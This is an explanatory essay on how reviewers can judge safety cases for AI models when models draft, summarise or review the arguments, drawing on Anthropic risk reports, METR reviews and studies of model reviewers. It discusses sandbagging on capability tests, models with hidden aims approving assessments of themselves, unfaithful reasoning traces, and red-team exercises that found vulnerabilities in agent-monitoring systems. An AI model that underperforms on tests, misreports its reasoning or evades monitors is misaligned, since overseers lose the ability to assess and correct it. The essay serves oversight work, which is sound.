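# How Far Reviewers Can Trust Compressed or Model-Written Reasoning in Safety Arguments

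## What is a reviewer being asked to trust?

A safety argument is written reasoning from evidence to the claim that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and defence industries have relied on such arguments for decades, and AI developers have started to write them for their models. A reviewer, such as a regulator or a company's board, must decide whether to accept the argument. Reviewers could seldom check every step even when people did all the writing. AI models now draft parts of safety arguments, shorten the material behind them and judge the finished text, so a reviewer may be asked to trust reasoning that no person has worked through from start to end.

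A safety case, or assurance case, is a full, structured argument that a system is safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard, quoted in the ministry's online guidance *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned critics against this approach because it gave a company little reason to examine the safety of its own system as a whole. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is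 safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a less than one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the system and with what safeguards. Critics of the method warn that a weak safety case can give false assurance, and safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for one that only rubber-stamps a decision.

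### A small example

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts a reader can trust. An argument, in this narrow sense, is the rule that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

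Suppose a developer wants to release a new language model and worries that it could help an amateur break into the computers that run a power grid. The developer sets the model a series of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. The model does worse than a cybersecurity apprentice would. The developer then writes what can be called the deployment argument:

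- **Claim:** this model may be deployed.
- **Step 1:** tests found no dangerous ability.
- **Step 2:** the tests would have found the ability if the model had it.

This is an inability argument, which aims to show that a system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. It follows the pattern in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which calls the central move substitution. The developer cannot observe attacks on real power grids, so it substitutes a claim about exercises for a claim about attacks. This works only if the exercises and the test conditions represent the real world, and the developer takes responsibility for that in Step 2.

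Step 2 has several defeaters, which are stated reasons why a step might fail. The exercises may be too unlike real networks. The testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists, as a standard premise of an inability argument, that further training on the test tasks reliably brings out the ability. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that tests for dangerous abilities assume the model is doing its best.

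Some arithmetic shows how much weight Step 2 carries. Say that before any testing the reviewer puts the chance that the model has the ability at 20 per cent, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. Let *d* be the chance that the tests would find the ability if the model had it. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

0.2 × (1 − *d*) / [0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8].

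This comes to about 2 per cent when *d* is 0.9 and about 11 per cent when *d* is 0.5. When *d* is zero, it stays at 20 per cent however many exercises the developer ran. The conclusion therefore fails if Step 2 does. Step 2 is also much harder to establish than Step 1, which a reader can confirm from a table of scores.

The deployment argument also depends on the unstated assumption that breaking into computers was the only dangerous ability worth testing for. Goemans and colleagues state this kind of assumption as a separate claim that the developer has identified all the major risks. Short arguments tend to omit such claims, and a reviewer who checks only what is written will miss them.

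### Where a model enters

The developer can give the test results to an AI model, the author model, and ask it to write the case for deployment. Step 1 requires little more than copying a score. Step 2 requires judging whether the exercises resemble real attacks, and the author model can write a fluent paragraph about that even if nothing supports what it says.

A model can also condense the evidence. Suppose the tests produced ten thousand pages of logs and the reviewer receives a two-page summary. In one log, the tested model got into the practice system and then stopped just short of retrieving the string. That episode is directly relevant to sandbagging, but the reviewer will learn of it only if the summary includes it.

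Finally, the developer or reviewer can give the argument to another model, which returns a verdict. Such a model is a model reviewer; papers also call it a monitor, judge or verifier. A verdict of "no faults found" is only as reliable as the model reviewer's record of finding real faults. This is the same problem as in Step 2, with the argument in place of the tested model.

One model could fill all these roles for a single document, and the evidence itself may also come from models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, anticipates a stage at which AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessment. It recommends that analysts then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

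### Reasoning traces and compression

Many current models write at length while working towards an answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning externalised because its intermediate steps take a form (text, symbols, a record of tool use) that an observer can inspect and check.

Two sets of traces are relevant to the deployment argument. The tested model wrote the first set while attempting the exercises, and a remark there about failing deliberately would count heavily against Step 2. The author model wrote another trace while drafting the argument, and it may contain doubts that the finished text omits.

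A trace is separate from the computation that produced the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the activity inside the network, the raw trace, a processed version of the trace, and the explanation that a user reads. Each step from the network to the explanation can lose information or distort it. The version a reader gets depends on the provider and the interface. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), in March 2026 Anthropic's user interface showed a summary of Claude Opus 4's trace while its programming interface returned the raw text, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral provided the raw text through both.

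Compression is any step that leaves the reviewer with less text than the reasoning or evidence contained. It comes in three main forms, and the important difference for a reviewer is whether someone could consult a fuller text.

A developer can train a model to reason in fewer words, which saves time and computation. The short trace is then the only one, so if a step is missing, the reviewer has no fuller version to check and cannot tell from the trace whether the network did the step internally or skipped it.

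**Summaries.** A summary is a shorter account of a trace, a set of documents or a body of evidence, written afterwards. The original usually survives, so somebody could in principle compare the two. Engineers wrote summaries long before language models existed. Under the guidance in ASEMS, the safety case brings together all of a project's safety information, and a separate Safety Case Report summarises its arguments. For traces, *MEMENTO* (2026), a method for teaching language models to manage their own context, tells a summarising model to cut each block to about a tenth of its length while keeping definitions, assumptions, intermediate results and important rejected attempts. The summariser must not add its own reasoning or repair mistakes. The ban on repairs matters to a reviewer because a summary that quietly corrected an error would present a better argument than the one the model made.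 Looser summaries can do other damage. Li and colleagues mention that summaries can lose the hedging, backtracking and self-correction a reader needs to judge confidence, and can add coherence that the original lacked.

**Redaction.** A company can remove material from a document before publishing it. The remaining text keeps its original wording, and some people have read the rest. Anthropic's reasons for redacting its public risk reports include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, and it commits to disclosing that each cut exists. Under its policy, a report is "significantly redacted" when someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The deployment argument could easily meet that definition. The developer has a good reason to cut the full description of the exercises, which might help attackers,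 but a reader would need it to judge Step 2.

### Sound, faithful, legible

An argument is sound when its steps are true and its conclusion follows from them. Who wrote it, and how, makes no difference. Nwadike and colleagues use the word "valid" for much the same property in a trace: each step is correct under the rules of its field, and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. (Logicians use "valid" more narrowly, for a conclusion that follows from its premises whether or not the premises are true.)

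A trace or summary is faithful when it reports what actually produced the answer. A faithful trace can still contain wrong reasoning. Readers also cannot assume that a trace is faithful. Several investigations, including Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), found traces that omitted what had driven the answer. An accurate summary of an unfaithful trace is unfaithful too.

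Reasoning is legible when its reader can follow it, so the same page may be legible to a security engineer but not to a board member. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) stresses that legibility does not measure correctness, since a reader may easily follow a trace that pursues wrong paths. The paper pairs legibility with coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Compression can make a text more legible while reducing its coverage.

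Each property can hold while the other two fail:

| Property | Question | A case where only this property holds |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Are the steps true, and does the conclusion follow? | A correct proof in a shorthand nobody can decode, which the model wrote after copying the answer from a hint |
| Faithful | Does the text report what produced the answer? | A jumble of half-words that does record the model's route, including the slip that made the answer wrong |
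| Legible | Can its reader follow it? | A clear page defending the tests from a false premise, which the model wrote after adopting the developer's opinion |

The decision to deploy needs a sound argument. Faithfulness matters most when a trace is itself evidence, as when a reviewer searches the tested model's traces for signs of sandbagging. Legibility makes checking possible, but readers can easily mistake it for soundness or faithfulness because it is the only one of the three they can recognise just by reading.

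### Why reviewers do not check everything

The most obvious obstacle is length. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases can become long because they analyse both the whole system and its components. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the test logs behind such a report can be far longer.

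Expertise is also scarce. Even the small deployment argument requires knowledge of real cyberattacks and of how to draw out a model's abilities, and few people have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The six reviewers had backgrounds that included safety engineering, governance and machine learning, and some had never worked on a safety case before.

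They also had little access. They worked mainly from published documents, with some clarification from the company beforehand and its comments on a draft near the end. The paper did not specify whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its tools and memory, and the reviewers did not see any formal hazard analyses the company may have carried out. Other reviewers get more access. For example, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages missing from the public version for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

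Reviewers also have limited time. Each member of the team that reviewed the DeepMind case spent about a day a week on it for three months. That came to roughly four person-months for the whole team and covered a single round of comments. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to publish their commentary within 30 days of receiving a report. Matching the DeepMind team's effort in that time would take four people working full-time. A slower review is more likely to be out of date, because developers keep changing their models and test results apply only to the model as it was on the day of the test.

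## Where do models already write, condense or review safety arguments?

Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August 2026, includes a review of its own argument by one of the company's models. One of its safety claims also depends on a model having read far more text than the staff could. The report covers the period up to 15 July and addresses three dangers: misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

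The misalignment section is structured much like a safety case. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), it rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. The small deployment argument left this last kind of claim unstated. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four lesser claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic concludes from each only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can together make a strong case if they would fail separately, but the case would be much weaker if a single flaw undermined two or three of them.

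Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from very low in February to low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic thinks its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it raised the rating to reflect uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A reviewer who checked every step of the written argument and found no fault could therefore reach a lower risk rating than Anthropic did.

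### Claude's review of the report

Anthropic's risk assessment includes a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", which begins on page 72, directly after the overall rating. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5, one of its most capable Claude models, access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and its codebase. The company asked the model to look for places where the draft misrepresented what the company knew, left something out or redacted too much. The model finished in 24 minutes.

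The review opens by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." The conflict is closer still, because Mythos 5 was apparently one of the two models that the section mainly assessed. The report has a separate part for "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2" (Model 2 is an unreleased internal model). A model with hidden aims would have a motive to approve a document arguing that hidden aims are very unlikely, so its approval adds little on that question unless other evidence already shows that the model is trustworthy.

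Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the argument relied, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that Claude judged to be among the most informative about model alignment. Claude thought the company could have published an abstracted version.

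The leak matters because a model trained on test material may do well on the test for that reason alone. If the leak included alignment tests, it would weaken the alignment assessment that supports Claim 3.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, given more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in greater detail, but it published the report without doing so. Readers learned more about the argument's faults from the model's review, but the review did not lead the company to fix them. A review done at the end of drafting will often have this result, whether a person or a model does it.

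Claude's criticisms and its approval deserve different weight. Anthropic's staff could check each criticism against the company's records without relying on Claude's reliability or motives. The approval, "largely faithful", covers everything Claude did not object to, so to weigh it a reader would need to know which documents Claude opened in those 24 minutes and how often the same set-up catches deliberately planted omissions.

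The review also described a disagreement that outsiders could not have seen in the finished report, which shows only one rating. According to Claude, senior staff had argued both for and against the higher rating, and the question was "genuinely contested" within Anthropic.

### The contractor transcripts

Anthropic runs blocking classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors lacked screening that could have stopped a dangerous applicant. A setting meant for internal use had switched off logging as well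 as blocking, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious conversations to review.

The company had to work out afterwards whether anyone had misused the access. At ten seconds per exchange, reading all 133 million would take one person about 185 working years. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 instead, with a prompt to flag harmful biological content, and ran it over every human turn from the period. The Next Web gives the results:

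| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| Of these, from Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful answers | 378 |
| Remainder | 62 |
| Read by staff | all 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they identified a handful of conversations that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

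This chain is good evidence for the limited conclusion that there were not hundreds of contractors openly asking for help with a weapon. If there had been, Sonnet 5 would probably have flagged many of them, and more than 62 transcripts would have remained without an innocent explanation. People also read all 62, so the finding that they were harmless does not rest on a model's judgement.

The conclusion that there was little or no misuse anywhere depends on Sonnet 5's sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations it would flag. Suppose the traffic included three harmful conversations and Sonnet 5's misses are unrelated. The chance that it misses all three is one in a thousand if it catches nine in ten, one in eight if it catches half, and about one in two if it catches a fifth. Misses may well be related, because people hiding a purpose tend to disguise it in similar ways. Staff could check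 sensitivity most directly by reading a random batch of unflagged transcripts or planting known harmful ones, but The Next Web's account mentions neither. The screening covered what the contractors typed, so an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer could have passed.

The red-teaming group is a weak point for reasons unrelated to the model. In a footnote, Anthropic writes that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A malicious contractor in that role would have had a ready excuse for asking about pathogens, and their transcripts would have been among the 378. Staff read 30 of these, so each transcript had about an 8 per cent chance of being read by a person.

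Anthropic writes that, after this discovery, it thinks undiscovered problems of the same kind are more likely to exist. In its February report, it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. It now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low, up from the very low rating it had published.

### What METR could see

METR, the independent evaluator, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Its reviewers' access varied considerably between reviews, but they saw more than the public did, and usually more than the team that assessed Google DeepMind's scheming case mainly from published documents.

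Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. METR followed up on the arguments and obtained further non-public evidence, some in writing and some in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. Anthropic (2025) also asked METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team whether the redactions were appropriate. METR agreed with the overall assessment, but it had to take some of the evidence on the word of Anthropic's staff because spoken answers left it little to inspect.

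METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 twice because the document changed. One review covers the version of 11 February 2026 and the other a version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, and named some places where more analysis would help. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the March document in content, though perhaps not in exact wording, and planned another review if any differences materially affected its opinions. Readers of the public version had to trust that it matched the March document.

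In the same month a METR staff member tested part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. The three-week attempt to defeat them uncovered several novel vulnerabilities (METR's *Updates*, 2026). Someone who only reads a safety argument is unlikely to find such faults. Anthropic's August report again relies on such systems. Its Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment, and an appendix describes automated monitoring of internal use. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found novel vulnerabilities.

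In May 2026, METR disagreed most sharply with the February report's section on automated research and development. Anthropic had argued there that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was judging the argument, so the risk could still have been very low. It used non-public material from Anthropic, some of it kept from an earlier review, so an outsider with only the public report could not have repeated its work. The review covered only this section and did not examine the unfiltered contractor platforms that the February report had overlooked.

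The October 2026 review of the August report's misalignment section had a much narrower basis. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They could test whether the conclusions followed from the stated facts, but they had to accept the facts. They would have seen any claim about the share of incidents caught by monitoring, for instance, without the data behind it. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication checks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, headed his discussion "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

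**November 2026.** METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research. After seeing the public report, a private version and other non-public data, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made its research "significantly faster" but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"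 would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was true if the central estimate was right. It was also consistent with a factor of 1.2, and it left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the real figure was above or below two. A reviewer who saw only the public version could have checked it against the estimate, found no error, and still got the wrong impression.

### Redaction as compression

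On the day of that review, METR released a separate study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It drew on far more access than the earlier reviews did. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and internal analyses, and held about 15 interviews. The work took about 11 weeks.

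Even so, Anthropic supplied the data and, in a few cases, withheld relevant information as too sensitive. The interviews also excluded certain topics. METR marks some points as hearsay. For example, it writes "We were told" that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than from AI working alone.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI, but with significant uncertainty, and saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within 12 months.

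METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, METR wrote, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

Someone who shortens a document normally tries to keep what matters most to the conclusion. Anthropic instead removed material that could help its competitors, and the best evidence of why its research had sped up was also the material most likely to help them. The public version therefore keeps the conclusions but omits much of the evidence for them. One index that the public can see, Anthropic's own measure of model ability based on benchmark scores, grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This supports the claim of a speed-up but gives a reader little help in judging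 whether AI caused it or whether it will continue.

The redactions most affect the finding about bottlenecks. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Outsiders would particularly want to check such a finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as thezvi points out. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its report of the facts, and another qualified team might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

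METR did secure some protection for readers. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended significantly on them, and publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the content. The incident that Claude wanted Anthropic to publish in abstracted form raises the same choice between removing a passage and replacing it with a vaguer one. A vaguer passage gives readers more information than a removal does, but they have to trust whoever wrote it.

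Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive. He added that publishing them would risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had got the trade-off right.

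The safety reason for the cuts is serious, because if rapid progress is dangerous, so are instructions for speeding it up. But it justifies cutting the same passages that a company would want to cut for profit, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers without the full text cannot tell how many of the cuts the safety reason alone would have required. METR could help with that question, as it did in 2025 when Anthropic asked for its opinion on the redactions. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would add a reader whose access the company does not control.

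Anthropic has since agreed to different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October it gave six METR employees access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The November assessment began before this arrangement and is separate from it. In that assessment, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence on the ground that it might help competitors. CNA's list of redactions does not include that ground, but the exception for architecture could cover some of the same material.

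## Does a right conclusion show that the reasoning is sound?

The public version of METR's study of Anthropic kept the conclusions but omitted much of the evidence. Its readers can still judge the reasoning by whether the conclusions look right, as people often do even when they can see every step of an argument. A true conclusion counts in favour of the reasoning behind it, because faulty reasoning reaches false conclusions more often than sound reasoning does. But faulty reasoning also reaches true conclusions, and this test works only for readers who already know which conclusions are true.

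Psychologists call the habit belief bias. Suppose that all flowers have petals and all roses have petals. Many people agree that roses must therefore be flowers. Roses are flowers, but the premises do not prove it, since they allow for things with petals that are not flowers. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. The table gives the share of arguments that they accepted:

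| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 92% | 46% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 92% | 8% |

Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found that a believable conclusion mainly made people more willing to accept any argument, good or bad. They did not find that people generally reason worse about things they already believe. One experiment, taken alone, suggests that people do, because whether the argument was valid made no difference to the result when the conclusion was believable.

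Some language models have the same bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that 12 of 14 models did better when logic and common sense agreed. The gap was 47 percentage points for one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, but under two points for the best models.

In safety arguments, the conclusion is a particularly poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound, because hardly anyone can check whether the conclusion is true. For example, Buhl and colleagues give a sample limit of one in ten million per year on the risk of a mass-casualty event. A system with a true risk of one in a hundred per year would exceed that limit by a factor of 100,000, but would still have a 99% chance of completing its first year without such an event.

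A long safe record can also mislead reviewers when the conditions behind it have changed. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. Nimrod XV230 crashed in September 2006, about a year and a half after the safety case was completed. Haddon-Cave's official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*, called the safety case "riddled with errors" and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. Those 30 years were evidence about the aircraft as crews had flown it in the past, but by the 2000s the Nimrods were ageing, harder to maintain and in heavier use, according to *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales.

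### Right answers with a false step

Researchers can measure how often faulty reasoning leads to a right answer only where they know the answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. The researchers kept only questions that had an exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a numbered solution to every question, 237 in all. The researchers planted no errors, so the models made every mistake themselves.

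Each solution was labelled for whether its final answer was right and for the first step, if any, that contained a false statement. Plausible claims without proof did not count as false, and neither did abandoned approaches. False statements made while trying an approach did count, even if they were corrected later. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

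The two sides agreed on whether the answer was right in 95.6 per cent of the solutions they both covered, and on whether there was any error in 79.3 per cent. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only about half the time. Of 99 questions that the team examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or physically defective. The team corrected these before using them.

The final labels were:

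- 130 solutions with a right answer and no false step
- 83 with a wrong answer
- 24 with a right answer and a false step, which Yeadon and colleagues call the critical set

Of the 154 right answers, 24 (about 16 per cent) included a false step in the reasoning. Most of these errors had little effect. Eight occurred in exploratory work or were repaired later in the solution, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips in algebra or numbers that did not affect the result.

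Among 154 correct answers, only two had errors that undermined the main argument. In one, the question asked which way a violin's resonance frequency moves when the player fits a mute. The model argued from the amplitude, a different quantity that happened to move the same way. A right answer on these questions was therefore good evidence that the main argument held. But identifying right answers required a reliable answer key, which a safety reviewer lacks.

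### What the answer key added

Eight model reviewers, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, read the solutions and reported whether each contained an error and, if so, where the first one was. In the blind condition they saw only the question and the solution. In a second condition they also saw a proposed answer labeled as unverified. In the certified condition they were given the reference answer, told it was correct, and warned that a right answer can follow a false step.

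Yeadon and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A reviewer who flags everything, or nothing, scores 0.5. The mean score rose from 0.637 in the blind condition to 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one. With the certified answer, reviewers flagged 84 per cent of faulty solutions, up from 62 per cent in the blind condition, and passed 76 per cent of clean ones, up from 66 per cent. They improved less at finding the error, naming the right step in 38 per cent of faulty solutions, up from 26 per cent.

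A rule that ignores the reasoning and flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the key would have scored higher than this average. It catches all 83 wrong answers and raises no false alarms but misses the whole critical set, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

The gain came almost entirely from solutions with a wrong answer, where seeing the certified answer raised the share flagged by about 30 percentage points. On the critical set the share fell by about 8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. There is therefore no evidence that the certified answer helped with these cases, and the set is too small to show that it hurt. Comparing two answers takes much less skill than checking a derivation. Qwen3-32B was little better than chance without the certified answer, but with it flagged 96 per cent of the wrong-answer solutions, against 99 per cent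 for Fable 5.

In another condition, the reviewers gave a blind verdict before seeing the certified answer. After seeing it, they flagged 94 per cent of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18 per cent of the critical ones. They also withdrew some correct objections to critical solutions once they saw that the answer was right.

### Swapping the certificate

These comparisons involve different solutions, and the critical ones might be harder to fault. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues kept the solutions the same and changed only the answer marked correct in the prompt. Seven of the reviewers took part.

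For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the researchers presented each solution's own answer as the certified one. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true certificate and 38.9 points lower than in the blind condition, so a false certificate was worse than none. In 177 cases, a reviewer had found the exact false step when blind. Reviewers passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true certificate, but in 98 when given the false one. Greater ability did not prevent this. Fable 5 flagged 83 per cent of the faulty solutions when blind and 19 per cent with the false certificate.

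The researchers also did the reverse with 50 clean solutions, certifying as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases, the reviewer blamed a step in the middle of the solution rather than its conclusion. An objection to a specific step can therefore come from a reviewer who started from the conclusion and then looked for a fault.

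Relying on a certificate is reasonable if the certificate is reliable, but in a safety review it may be only an expectation. For example, a developer might give a model reviewer the deployment argument and mention that the safety team has already approved the model. The approval then serves as a certificate, but nobody can look up whether it is correct. A reviewer could easily test whether it influences the model reviewer by running the same argument without the approval, and again with the opposite verdict. If the list of faults changes, the model reviewer has been responding partly to the verdict.

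The swap experiment is the stronger part of the study, since all seven reviewers moved in the same direction and the text of each solution stayed the same. The critical set is weaker evidence because it has 24 solutions, and the lead author adjudicated the labels for 16 of them. Physics problems also have definite answers and explicit steps, whereas Step 2 of the deployment argument is a matter of judgement. The errors were ordinary mistakes, so the figures do not show how reviewers would do against a model trying to hide a flaw.

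### When problems get longer than the training examples

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids disputes about labels by using problems in which a program can check every step. The problems are artificial school arithmetic, such as calculating the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees there and the number of organs in each manatee. A trace is valid if it defines each quantity before using it, uses the prescribed inputs, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the requested quantity.

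The researchers trained small language models from scratch, using only valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested them on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length:

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

At every length from 20 to 23 operations, about a third of the invalid traces still reached the right answer. But invalid traces became much more common as the problems grew, so they accounted for a growing share of the right answers. A right conclusion is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning on unfamiliar problems, where faulty reasoning is more common. Safety arguments about a new model often involve such problems, so an author model's good record on familiar cases may not carry over.

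When a trace used a wrong input but still reached the right answer, it was usually because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one or because a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Such luck is unusually common in this benchmark because its arithmetic uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 22. At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces behind right answers contained no mistake that a reader could find without comparing the trace with the problem. Similarly, a deployment argument can be consistent and still rest on the wrong exercises.

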